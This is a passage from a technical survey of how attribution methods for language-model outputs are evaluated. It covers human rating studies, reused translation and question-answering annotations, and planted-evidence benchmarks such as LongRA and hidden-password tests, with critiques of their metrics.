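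The Bell number case belongs to the largest group, where the model used the right word but misunderstood it. Human labels can't reveal such an error, since the map matches them. Only 32 of the 211 errors, about 15%, involved a low score on a word the model should have used. It is hard to tell whether the low scores caused even these errors, because the researchers examined only incorrect programs, and correct programs might have low scores on important words just as often.

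The maps explained 54 of CodeGen's 172 errors but only 3 of GPT-4's 39. Errors such as infinite loops, wrong array indices and undefined variables usually had no visible connection to the task description. Attribution to the prompt may therefore explain even fewer of the errors that stronger models make.

### Asking people to judge finished maps

Kou and colleagues also showed maps to 22 computer science students with an average of 5.62 years of programming experience. The students read eight task descriptions and the programs CodeGen wrote for them. For each task, they saw three versions of the description, each highlighting the top ten tokens from a different method. The versions appeared in random order, without the methods' names. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated how closely the highlights matched their own attention, how well the highlights explained the model's success or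 failure, and whether they would want to see them in practice.

Participants rated SHAP highest on all three questions. For how well each method matched their own attention, SHAP's average rating was 5.13, against 4.59 for input × gradient and 3.62 for a map based on attention weights. However, input × gradient agreed with the programmers' labels better than SHAP did, with an F1 of 49.2% against 41.1% for CodeGen's top ten tokens.

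Both results are supposed to measure plausibility for the same model. The students saw only eight tasks, so chance may account for some of the difference. The students may also have reacted to how the highlights looked as a whole, such as whether they formed readable phrases, which token-by-token scoring largely ignores. Kou and colleagues recommend perturbation methods partly because of these ratings, but the students never saw BERT masking, the perturbation method that had matched the labels best.

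In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of attribution maps. Their perturbation framework, MExGen, scores whole sentences of a document and then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, which saves model runs. It can use different scoring algorithms, including C-LIME, which fits a linear surrogate, and L-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values using only nearby text.

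The study used ten news articles and summaries from DistilBART, a small summarization model. Each participant made seven pairwise comparisons in an online survey. The study counted answers from 88 participants, who worked at a large technology company and described themselves as machine learning practitioners who used language models. The survey took up to about 30 minutes, and each person received company credit worth $12.50.

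Participants said which map better explained how the model had generated the summary. The test score in the table measures comprehensiveness, based on the summary's log-probability when up to 20% of the tokens are removed, and higher scores are better. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people had no real preference. Because there were three comparisons, it had to be below 0.017 to count as significant.

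| Comparison | Test scores | People's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME and L-SHAP | 13.6 and 13.8 | C-LIME better (p = 0.011) |
| C-LIME and PartitionSHAP | 13.6 and 9.4 | No clear difference (p = 0.57) |
| L-SHAP and PartitionSHAP | 13.8 and 9.4 | PartitionSHAP ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.046) |

People distinguished two methods that scored almost equally in the perturbation test, but did not distinguish C-LIME from PartitionSHAP, an existing method that scored much worse. These comparisons give little support to Monteiro Paes and colleagues' description of the user study as consistent with their automated evaluation.

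Participants' preferences also differed from the automated test results on how to measure the change in the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities whenever they are available, based on the automated tests. But participants preferred maps based on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, by 64% to 31%, and 57% thought those maps explained the model better, against 35% for log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures how people perceive an explanation, and not necessarily its fidelity.

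### How nearby highlights change what people see

People don't read the colours in a saliency map exactly as shown. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured words and told them that a model had used the words to decide whether each sentence stated a fact. The workers rated how important one random word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random in one experiment, with 64 people, and came from SHAP scores for a real classifier in another, with 36.

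If people read heat maps literally, the colour of a word would fully determine its rating. Jacovi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings and found that the colours of neighbouring words mattered too. With random colours, there were two opposite effects:

- In a common phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. This is assimilation.
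- Next to an unrelated word with a strong colour, a word seemed less important. This is contrast.

With SHAP scores, both effects appeared again but came from the word on the right within a phrase. This makes the direction of the distortion hard to predict, so a benchmark can't simply correct for it. Word length, capitalisation and grammatical role also affected the ratings, as an earlier study had found with restaurant reviews.

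A word's own colour was still by far the best predictor of its rating, so neighbouring words probably matter most when two maps are nearly equal. The experiments used a classifier, but maps for generated text also show readers coloured words. Jacovi and colleagues question whether researchers should keep presenting scores word by word. Colouring whole phrases, as MExGen does, should remove the effect of neighbouring words within a phrase, though perhaps not between phrases.

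When prose replaces or accompanies the colours, people also rate the writing of the model that produced it, so their ratings are a weaker measure of the attribution method. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a language model to turn MExGen's highest-scoring sentences and phrases into a single sentence, and instructs it not to mention scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) keeps the heat map and adds an explanation written by a second model, which receives an image of the map and a list of its main features.

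### Choosing between the protocols

| Protocol | What people do | Scale and cost | Consistency of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated Lambada | Rank words, or guess the final word from them | 107 passages, two volunteers for each | Kappa 0.63 on about 16 passages |
| Programmer attention set | Mark words essential to a task | 1,138 tasks, 192 person-hours | Kappa 0.68 at first, then 0.72 and 0.73 |
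| Kou and colleagues' ratings | Rate highlighted descriptions | 8 tasks, 22 students | Average ratings, no kappa |
| MExGen study | Choose between two maps | 10 articles, 88 people, about $1,100 in total | Shares of people choosing each map |

The kappas for Lambada and the programmer set are not directly comparable. In the guessing game, two rationales can differ because the selectors ranked words differently or because one predictor guessed sooner. The programmers had only one source of disagreement and had agreed on rules to reduce it.

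An advantage of the guessing game is that a second person tests the labels. If that person can't guess the target from the chosen words, the rationale grows or the attempt fails. Nothing similar tests a programmer's judgement that "closer" is essential. But the game takes two people and up to 15 guesses to label a single word of output, and people could guess many words, such as "the", from little context. Marking the prompt is more practical for a long output if one set of labels is enough for the whole output.

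The MExGen survey took at most about 44 hours of participants' time, less than a quarter of the time spent on the programmer set. But it compared only a few methods, and testing a new method would require new participants. Such a study is most useful for deciding how to present attributions to users. It would be more informative if the options included a random map, since people in the study by Jacovi and colleagues rated the importance of words even when the colours were random.

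### Human labels since 2025

Few new human-labelled datasets for scoring attributions of generated text seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. Researchers still record what people look at, but mostly for other purposes. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) tracks programmers' eyes to find the tokens they pause on, and uses the results to fine-tune a code model. *EyeMulator* (2025) also trains code models on gaze data. The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) contains eye-tracking data for language models' responses.

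Gaze data could in principle provide labels without asking anyone to define importance. But people also pause on words that are long, rare or difficult, and a programmer reading existing code isn't choosing the words that explain a model's output. Before basing a benchmark on gaze, researchers would have to show that pauses predict something like success in the guessing game.

Other recent work uses little or no human labelling. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports no research with human subjects, although its purpose is to show token importance to people. Pramanik and colleagues used language models to label their 2,000 paragraphs. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used 30 human-labelled examples for each of two text classification datasets, and a language model to annotate the training data.

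## Reusing annotations from translation and question answering

People have already annotated many texts for other purposes, such as linking the words of a translation to the original or recording which passage an answer came from. A benchmark can reuse these annotations by treating the translated word or the answer as the target, and the linked source text as the tokens that should score highly. This costs far less than collecting new labels, but the annotations describe the texts, such as which words correspond or where a fact appears, and not any model.

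### Word alignments

A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Vafa and colleagues used a public set of 500 German–English sentence pairs aligned by hand. They used each method to find a rationale for every English word produced by a small German-to-English translation model, then compared the German words in that rationale with those linked to the English word in the alignment.

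The set contains both "sure" and "possible" links. Alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, treats them differently:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here A is the method's set of links, S the sure links, and P all the links people marked, sure or possible. A perfect score is 0, and a method that finds none of the links scores 1. If people marked four sure links and two possible ones, a method that returns only the four sure links has an AER of 0, because leaving out a possible link doesn't raise the AER. A method that returns all six and two wrong ones has an AER of 1 − (4 + 6) / (8 + 4), or about 0.17.

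| Method | Average rationale length | AER | Accuracy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient norms | 10.2 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × embedding | 13.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Greedy rationalization, which adds tokens until the model predicts the target, has the lowest error, but mostly because it stops sooner. If an English word has one sure link, a rationale of ten German words has an AER of 0.82 even when it includes the correct word. The last column avoids this length penalty because it covers only the first source token each method chose. Attention averaged over all layers is slightly ahead on that measure.

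Vafa and colleagues also report F1 and intersection over union, which is the number of words two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For greedy rationalization, F1 is 0.24 and intersection over union is 0.40. But F1 is never lower than intersection over union for the same pair of sets, so these averages can't describe the same comparison. The ranking within each column is safer to use than the values.

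The model splits rare words into pieces, but people had aligned whole words, so Vafa and colleagues merged the rationales of a word's pieces. For the first-token score, they counted a word as correct if any of its pieces was correct. They also computed the rationales for the human reference translation, which the model might not have written. Because the method stops only once the model predicts the target, the rationale may grow to include the full context if the model still predicts another word.

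Alignments also leave out words that matter to a translation. In "Le chien est noir", an alignment links "Le" only to "The", but the form of "Le" also depends on the English word "dog", because its translation, "chien", is masculine. Alignments can't label the generated prefix either, because they only link words across the two languages. The rationales included English words from earlier in the translation, but the comparison ignored them.

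### Words that settle an ambiguous pronoun

In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) collected annotations that are closer to attribution labels. English "it" becomes "il" or "elle" in French, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. In one of their examples, someone asks "Have we got her report?" and the reply is "Yes, it's in the infirmary already". The right pronoun is "il" because the French word for "report", "rapport", is masculine, but the noun appears only in the question.

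Yin and colleagues hired 20 professional translators. Each saw an English sentence from film subtitles, two French translations that differed in the pronoun, and up to five preceding sentences in each language. The translators chose the correct version and then highlighted the words that had helped them most. They were to mark only the most salient word if several would each have been enough. The dataset, SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), has about 14,000 examples.

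The study varied the amount of context to check whether people needed it. They chose correctly 78.4% of the time with no preceding sentences and 95.9% of the time with five. In a parallel task on words with several meanings, accuracy was 88.7% with or without the preceding sentences, so labels on them would have meant little.

The translators agreed on the pronoun in 91.0% of comparisons, but the average F1 between their highlighted words was 0.52. Yin and colleagues call this high, although two professionals often marked different words, perhaps because a noun, its article and an earlier pronoun can all indicate the same gender. When the translators highlighted the noun the pronoun refers to, they chose the French word about three times as often as the English one. When a model translates a whole passage, the earlier French sentences are part of its generated prefix, so a benchmark that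 scored only the English text would discard many of the most useful labels.

Yin and colleagues then tested how much a translation model depended on the highlighted words. The model had to prefer the correct French version to the incorrect one, with different parts of the context masked. They repeated the test on a second version, which they had trained further to direct its attention to the highlighted words:

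| Context | Correct, original model | Correct, after training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words masked | 75.1% | 55.0% |
| Random 10% of words masked | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| All context masked | 65.3% | 68.7% |

Masking the highlighted words hurt the original model barely more than masking random ones. A faithful attribution map for that model might well have ranked other words higher, and so scored lower on SCAT. After the extra training, the same labels matched the model's behaviour much better. The comparison is only approximate, because the two kinds of mask may not cover the same number of words. Masking itself can also disrupt a model's performance, and the model with extra training did worse without the highlighted words than without any context.

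Yin and colleagues add that choosing between two finished translations differs from translating. Someone writing the French sentence might look more at the English, and both the original model and one of the retrained versions seemed to rely more on the English context than on the French.

### Finding the context-dependent words first

SCAT fixes the target in advance, since it is always a pronoun. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a framework that identifies which words of a translation depend on context. It works in two steps.

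In the first step, the model translates a sentence with its context and produces, for example, "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they"). PECoRe then runs the same French words through the model without the context and compares the probabilities at each position. One way to measure the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

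The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If the model gives "elles" and "ils" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the context, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it, the divergence is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83 with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0 if the context makes no difference. PECoRe marks a token as context-dependent when its divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for the sentence.

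The second step looks for the cues, the context words responsible for the change. PECoRe applies an attribution method to the difference between the two predictions, here the shift from "ils" to "elles", and keeps the context words with unusually high scores. The prediction made without context serves as the foil, so nobody has to choose one by hand.

To evaluate the framework, Sarti and colleagues needed labels for both the dependent words and their cues. They cleaned the 1,000 test examples in SCAT and kept only 250, in a set called SCAT+. Automatic rules had found the pronouns in SCAT and sometimes matched the "it" inside a word such as "hit". In other examples, the cue was in the same sentence as the pronoun, so the example couldn't test the use of earlier context. Sarti and colleagues added 400 examples from DiscEval-MT, a handwritten test set, and labelled the cues themselves.

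They also checked whether the model needed the context. These are the results for the larger of their two English–French models after fine-tuning:

| Test set | Correct with context | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|
| SCAT+, pronouns | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, word choice | 38% | 10% |

On the DiscEval-MT pronouns, more than half of the model's correct translations were also correct without the context. The model often got these right by defaulting to the masculine form or the most common meaning. A benchmark shouldn't penalize an attribution method for ignoring a cue that the model didn't need.

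KL divergence was at least as good at finding the labelled words as measures based on the chosen token's probability alone. The share of attribution that fell on the context did poorly. Gradient methods were the most reliable for finding the cues, although their results varied widely between examples. Sarti and colleagues also tried the single attention head that best matched each dataset's labels. Its accuracy dropped more than that of the other methods when they used the words PECoRe had found instead of those people had labelled.

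Some of PECoRe's apparent errors came from gaps in the labels. It marked "votre" and "toi" as context-dependent because earlier lines had set a formal or informal tone. SCAT+ labels only the gender of pronouns, so these counted as mistakes. The labels were also made for reference translations, so Sarti and colleagues used an automatic word aligner to transfer them to the models' own translations. The aligner can make errors, but transferring the labels avoids having to explain text the model wouldn't have produced.

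On unlabelled Wikipedia text, PECoRe found connections that an annotator would be unlikely to mark. In one example, a sentence reported a "26-00" win for South Africa. The model translated the score as "26:00" with context and as "26" without it. PECoRe traced "26:00" to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence.

### Passages that support an answer

Question-answering datasets often record where the evidence for an answer is. *SEMQA* (2023) introduced QuoteSum, a collection of human-written answers that combine quotations from several sources. Its purpose was to help models write answers that readers can check quickly. Each quoted span is marked with the number of its source passage, so the span can serve as a target and the passage as its label. Similarly, for Verifiability-Granular, which Phukan and colleagues used in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (2024), people marked key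 tokens in an answer and identified the passage that supports them.

These passage-level labels are coarser than those in SCAT. A method can score every token, but the benchmark only measures whether it picks the right passage. An attribution map that highlights an irrelevant word in that passage scores as well as one that highlights the exact date or name. The answers also come from the dataset, not from the model under test.

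Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a new method, TokenShapley, on both sets. For every token in the passages, TokenShapley stores a numerical representation of the words before it. For a token in the answer, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words most resemble the question and the answer so far, then calculates Shapley values for these candidates. In the version they tested, a group of candidates is worth 1 if its closest member is identical to the answer token, and 0 otherwise.

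Suppose the answer token is "1913" and the candidates are "1913" and "1927", with "1927" closer. The group containing only "1913" has a value of 1. Adding "1927" lowers the value to 0, because the closest candidate is now wrong. Averaged over both orders of adding the candidates, "1913" scores 0.5 and "1927" scores −0.5. The passage's score is the sum of these scores over all tokens in the passage and the answer span.

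Only an exact copy of the answer token can receive a positive score. This suits QuoteSum, where the marked spans are quotations, but it means that "two" in a passage can't receive a positive score when the answer contains "2". The Shapley values describe how well this lookup predicts the answer, not whether the language model would change its answer if a passage were missing.

Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with the hidden-state matching of Phukan and colleagues, quoting the original results and also running the method again. The figures are percentages of correct passages:

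| Method | QuoteSum, Mistral | QuoteSum, Yi | Verifiability-Granular, Mistral | Verifiability-Granular, Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching, original results | 89.95 | 89.24 | 77.71 | 77.61 |
| Hidden-state matching, new run | 80.73 | 75.59 | 71.28 | 61.54 |
| TokenShapley | 92.20 | 91.27 | 84.77 | 84.77 |

The paper claims an improvement of 11–23%, which is roughly the difference from the new run. Compared with the original results, the lead is about 2 percentage points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular. Verifiability-Granular has only 197 examples, so 7 points is about 14 answers.

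These labels provide little information about the model, as an even simpler baseline shows. Xiao and colleagues used a separate text-similarity model from OpenAI to compare the answer with each passage. This method chose the right passage for 53.38% of QuoteSum and 70.05% of Verifiability-Granular, without any information from the language model whose answers it was supposed to explain. On Verifiability-Granular, it was almost as accurate as the new run of hidden-state matching for Mistral, and more accurate than the one for Yi.

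Xiao and colleagues reused a third set of annotations, from Natural Questions, where people had marked the part of a Wikipedia page that answers a question. When each method chose five sentences, TokenShapley had an F1 of 0.417 and ContextCite, a linear surrogate method, had 0.412. On news summaries, they removed the chosen sentences and measured the fall in the log-probability of the summary. The fall was larger for ContextCite than for TokenShapley, at 1.38 versus 1.01 with Llama 3 and 1.48 versus 1.33 with Mistral. ContextCite's fitting procedure targets this measure directly, which helps explain the difference.

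### When the evidence and the cause are different tokens

Sarti and colleagues also applied PECoRe to a chat model asked for the age of a fictional church. The prompt included an instruction to answer in a few words, and the passage gave 1877 as the year the church was built. The model replied that the church was "143 years old (built in 1877)". The date in the passage is the evidence for both numbers, so a QuoteSum-style label would mark that date. PECoRe linked the "1877" in the answer to the date, but linked "143" to the instruction to be brief. Without the instruction and the passage, the model had given a different age and a long explanation.

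The instruction plausibly influenced the form of the answer, although it contains no information about the church. If a benchmark scores only the passages, a method gets no credit for identifying the instruction. However, the link between the instruction and the answer came from an attribution method, and Sarti and colleagues didn't test it by removing only the instruction.

The cause of an answer may also lie outside the prompt, as it seems to have in the Inseq demonstration where a model could answer without its Wikipedia passages. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) distinguishes between the circuits, or internal components, that a model uses to answer from memory and those it uses to copy from the context. In the same study, a model that had originally relied on memory could be made to answer from the context instead. Two identical answers to the same prompt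 could therefore need different attribution maps, but a dataset of supporting passages gives both the same label.

Someone reusing a question answering dataset can run every question without its passages, as Sarti and colleagues did with translations, and exclude those the model still answers correctly. For the remaining questions, the model needed something in the context. But if several passages contain the answer, removing the labelled one may not change the model's answer.

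## Building inputs whose important tokens are known in advance

A designer who writes a benchmark's inputs can decide where the evidence goes. For example, the designer can state a password once in the middle of an unrelated essay, then ask for the password at the end of the prompt. The sentence containing the password is labeled as important, and the essay is treated as a distractor. A script can produce thousands of these prompts without any manual annotation. But the labels are correct only if the model uses the planted sentence and ignores the essay, and the designer has to check this for every model.

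### LongRA: a word pair and a digression

Vafa and colleagues built LongRA (long-range agreement) from pairs of related words, such as a country and its capital. Each of its 15 types of relationship has a template. The one for capitals begins "When my flight landed in Japan, I converted my currency and slowly fell asleep." A sentence in parentheses about a bad dream follows, and the prompt ends with "I was staying in the capital," after which the model should write "Tokyo". The rationale should contain "Japan", the antecedent. The sentence in parentheses is the distractor.

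Prompts had to meet three conditions. Both words of the pair had to be single tokens for GPT-2, so that no rationale could contain half an antecedent. GPT-2 had to complete the pair correctly, and its prediction had to be the same with and without the distractor. This left 175 prompts:

| Method | Average rationale length in tokens | Contains the antecedent | Avoids the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
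| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 100% | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 99% | 13% |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 99% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 100% | 12% |
| Gradient × embedding | 38.0 | 99% | 1% |

Nearly every rationale contains the antecedent, so that column can't separate the methods. The last column depends partly on rationale length. By a rough count, the Japan prompt has 42 tokens, 19 of them in the distractor, so any rationale of more than 23 tokens must include some of the distractor. Three of the methods average more than that. But length doesn't explain the whole difference. The prompt's last token plus six others drawn at random would avoid the distractor only about 2% of the time, far less often than the greedy rationales do. These results are for the version of GPT-2 that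 Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on incomplete text. With the original model, 30% of greedy rationales avoided the distractor, compared with 0–8% for the other methods.

The remaining 57% of greedy rationales may still be correct. In each one, at some point, a word from the digression helped GPT-2 more than any remaining word from the relevant sentences did. The filter doesn't rule this out, because it compares only the most probable word. If the digression lowered the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.9 to 0.5, the prompt would still pass.

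The labels also leave out some important tokens. "Capital" matters to the prediction of "Tokyo", but including it in a rationale doesn't improve the score. In the template that leads from "uncles" to "aunts", the last sentence mentions that women were allowed, which is also strong evidence for "aunts". Pramanik and colleagues still used LongRA in 2026, but with perturbation tests instead of these counts.

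### Joining two unrelated translations

Vafa and colleagues made distractors for translation by joining examples at random. They had a German–English model translate 1,000 sentences separately, then paired the results into 500 longer examples, each with two German sentences followed by their English translations.

Suppose the German text is "Der Hund schläft. Das Brot ist teuer." and the English is "The dog is sleeping. The bread is expensive." A rationale for "dog" should contain nothing from the sentence about bread, so including "Brot" is a crossover. A rationale for "expensive" crosses over if it includes "Hund" or the English word "dog", which the model has already written by then. Markers for the start or end of a sentence don't count as crossovers.

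| Method | Crossovers per rationale, German side | Crossovers per rationale, English side | Rationales that cross over, German side | Rationales that cross over, English side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient norms | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
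| Gradient × embedding | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |

Greedy rationalization has the fewest crossovers, but on the German side, a smaller share of gradient-norm rationales contain any. Greedy rationales that cross over include about 1.3 wrong German tokens on average, compared with almost 7 for gradient norms. The ranking on the German side therefore depends on whether the metric counts wrong tokens or rationales with at least one wrong token.

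Vafa and colleagues reason that the model generated each translation from only one German sentence, so the other sentence can't belong in the rationale. But the model's input contains both German sentences when the attribution methods run, so if the sentences share a name, the model could use either occurrence. A designer could test for this by scoring the first translation with and without the second German sentence.

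### Hiding a password in a long text

Needle-in-a-haystack tests measure whether a model can find a fact in a long input by placing one sentence in unrelated text and asking about it. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to attribution. The input consists of a system prompt, a long distractor passage, a secret message and a question. The message gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the question asks for the password. Once the model has answered correctly, each attribution method scores every input token for its contribution to the answer "Yin".

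The hit ratio is the attribution mass on everything except the distractor passage:

$$\text{Hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on the system prompt, secret message and question}}{\text{score on all input tokens}}$$

Zhang and colleagues moved the secret message from 10% to 90% of the way through the text and averaged the results. These are the hit ratios for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
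|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.50% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 1.88% |
| Input × gradient | 12.20% | 4.44% | 3.49% | 1.68% |
| Gradient norms | 11.49% | 8.21% | 4.44% | 2.28% |
| TDD | 15.57% | 10.83% | 7.29% | 3.37% |
| AtMan | 19.94% | 16.69% | 12.67% | 4.34% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73% | 14.82% | 9.91% | 5.24% |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 18.27% | 12.28% | 6.62% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.75% | 31.72% | 25.54% | 18.83% |

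TDD converts the model's internal representations into predictions over the vocabulary and tracks how they change from token to token. AtMan alters the attention to each token and measures the effect. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values. AT2 is the attention-based method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also tested attention rollout. They conclude that the methods become less accurate as inputs get longer, and that several come close to the equal-score baseline beyond 2,000 tokens. In one AT2 map, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the".

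A high hit ratio doesn't show that a method found the password. The equal-score baseline implies that about 75 tokens count as relevant, but the secret message has only 17. A method could score 100% by putting all its attribution on the last words of the question, which often get high scores in ordinary attribution maps. Reporting the secret message's share separately would show when this happens.

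### Attention Bias Optimization

The last method in the table, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), is Zhang and colleagues' own. It grew out of an experiment with three contradictory messages, which gave the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model tended to choose the first one. When the researchers increased the attention to the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, making it more likely than "Yin".

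ABO gives each input token a number, α, and adds it to the attention scores for that token in every layer. It then adjusts these numbers over 50 to 200 steps to minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_{\alpha}(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here p_α is the probability of the target y with the adjusted attention, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every α down, so a token keeps a high value only if lowering it would make the target less likely. The final values are the attribution scores.

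Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement of 10–30% over existing methods. With a single-token password, ABO's lead over the best alternative ranges from 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points across three models. They report no error bars. ABO also did well when they removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly using the tokens ABO kept and 36.2% using the tokens AT2 kept. With half the tokens removed, the difference was only 0.5 points.

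However, ABO explains the target using an attention pattern that the model didn't use when it wrote the answer. Its hit ratio therefore shows that ABO can locate the planted text, but not that it describes how the model originally produced the answer.

### Why the hit ratio falls with length

A longer prompt lowers the hit ratio even if the attribution method works just as well. Suppose k of the n tokens are relevant and each scores r times as much as a distractor token. The hit ratio is then

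$$H = \frac{rk}{rk + (n-k)}$$

If 100 relevant tokens each score ten times as much as a distractor token, the hit ratio is 1,000 / (1,000 + 400), or 71%, in a 500-token prompt and 1,000 / (1,000 + 3,900), or 20%, in a 4,000-token prompt. The method distinguishes relevant tokens from distractors equally well in both prompts, but the longer one has many more distractors, and their small scores add up.

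Solving the formula for r gives the average advantage of a relevant token over a distractor token:

$$r = \frac{H}{1-H} \times \frac{n-k}{k}$$

The equal-score baseline is k/n, so the published results are enough for an approximate calculation:

| Method and model | Prompt lengths | Hit ratio | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 and 4,000 | 11.49%, then 2.28% | 1.6, then 1.2 |
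| AT2, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 and 4,000 | 21.15%, then 6.62% | 3.3, then 3.7 |
| ABO, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 and 4,000 | 41.75%, then 18.83% | 8.8, then 12.1 |
| AT2, Mistral-7B | 1,000 and 10,000 | 20.43%, then 5.59% | 3.3, then 8.2 |

AT2's hit ratio on Mistral falls by almost three quarters, while its advantage per token more than doubles. On Llama-2-7B, however, AT2's advantage reaches 5.7 at 2,000 tokens and drops to 3.7 at 4,000, so its attributions may really get worse near the longest input that model accepts. But most of the decline that Zhang and colleagues report for the better methods comes from the growing number of distractor tokens. That growth doesn't explain ABO's lead over the other methods, because all of them were given the same prompts at each length.

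The hit ratio is still useful for measuring how much of a map's total score is on irrelevant text. To compare prompts of different lengths, a benchmark should also report the equal-score baseline or the advantage per token.

### Do distractors really have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues say that the distractors in their prompts have zero causal influence on the output. They base this on how they built the prompts and on the model answering correctly, but a correct answer shows only that the distractors didn't change the answer. If the distractors made "Yin" less likely, some attribution to them would be right.

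For simple retrieval, the assumption seems reasonable. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small models for a four-digit code and varied the text around it. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, the median probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the correct code was still 99.6% of what it was without them. With the same length of sentences like "The secret code of the river is 4821", it was below 1%. Much of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In shorter prompts, five models answered 97–100% of questions correctly when there were no such sentences and 25–52% when there was at least one. Sentences about other words made little difference. However, the probability that OLMo-2-1B gave the correct code fell by over 40% with only about 2,000 tokens of neutral text.

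The assumption is much weaker for tasks that require reasoning. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. A benchmark that added distractors to such problems and treated them as unimportant would penalise an attribution method for detecting their real effect on the output.

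A designer can check the distractors with an ablation, which changes one part of the prompt and measures the effect on the original target:

1. Record the log-probability of "Yin" with the full prompt.
2. Replace the distractor passage with other neutral text of the same length. The message and the question stay in the same positions, so any change comes from the wording.
3. Remove the distractor passage. This also shows the effect of its length, though it moves the message closer to the question.
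4. Restore the passage and replace the secret message instead, to see how large a real effect is.

If replacing the passage changes the log-probability by 0.01 and replacing the message changes it by 8, the designer can treat the passage as irrelevant. If replacing the passage changes it by 0.5, the designer should drop the prompt or stop counting attribution to the passage as an error. The total change may also be small because sentences in the passage have opposite effects that cancel out, so it helps to replace the passage in parts for a sample of prompts.

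The designer shouldn't hide the distractor tokens from the model while leaving gaps in the position numbers, because an ablation would then mistake an effect of the masking for an effect of the distractors. When Liu tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, although the same text did no harm when it was visible. The model had probably never seen such gaps in training.

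Planted evidence can be an example to reason from rather than a fact to copy. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a series of examples from which to infer a rule. Most of the examples fitted more than one rule, and one critical example settled which was right. A good attribution method should identify that example. A simple method did best, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. The ambiguous examples still narrow down the possible rules, so they aren't strictly distractors, and a score like the hit ratio would be unsuitable.

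### When the model already knows the answer

Planted evidence, like the supporting passages in a question-answering dataset, is a valid label only if the model needs it to answer the question. Pramanik and colleagues combine SciQ questions with passages from NarrativeQA. Some SciQ questions, such as where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, can be answered from the model's memory.

LongRA has the same weakness, because its filter removes the distractor but never the antecedent. One template includes the phrase "started working" and ends with "But today, it did not", with "work" as the target. A model could easily write "work" without having read "working". Nearly all the greedy rationales contain the antecedent, so it probably helped GPT-2, but a designer would have to repeat the check for a newer model.

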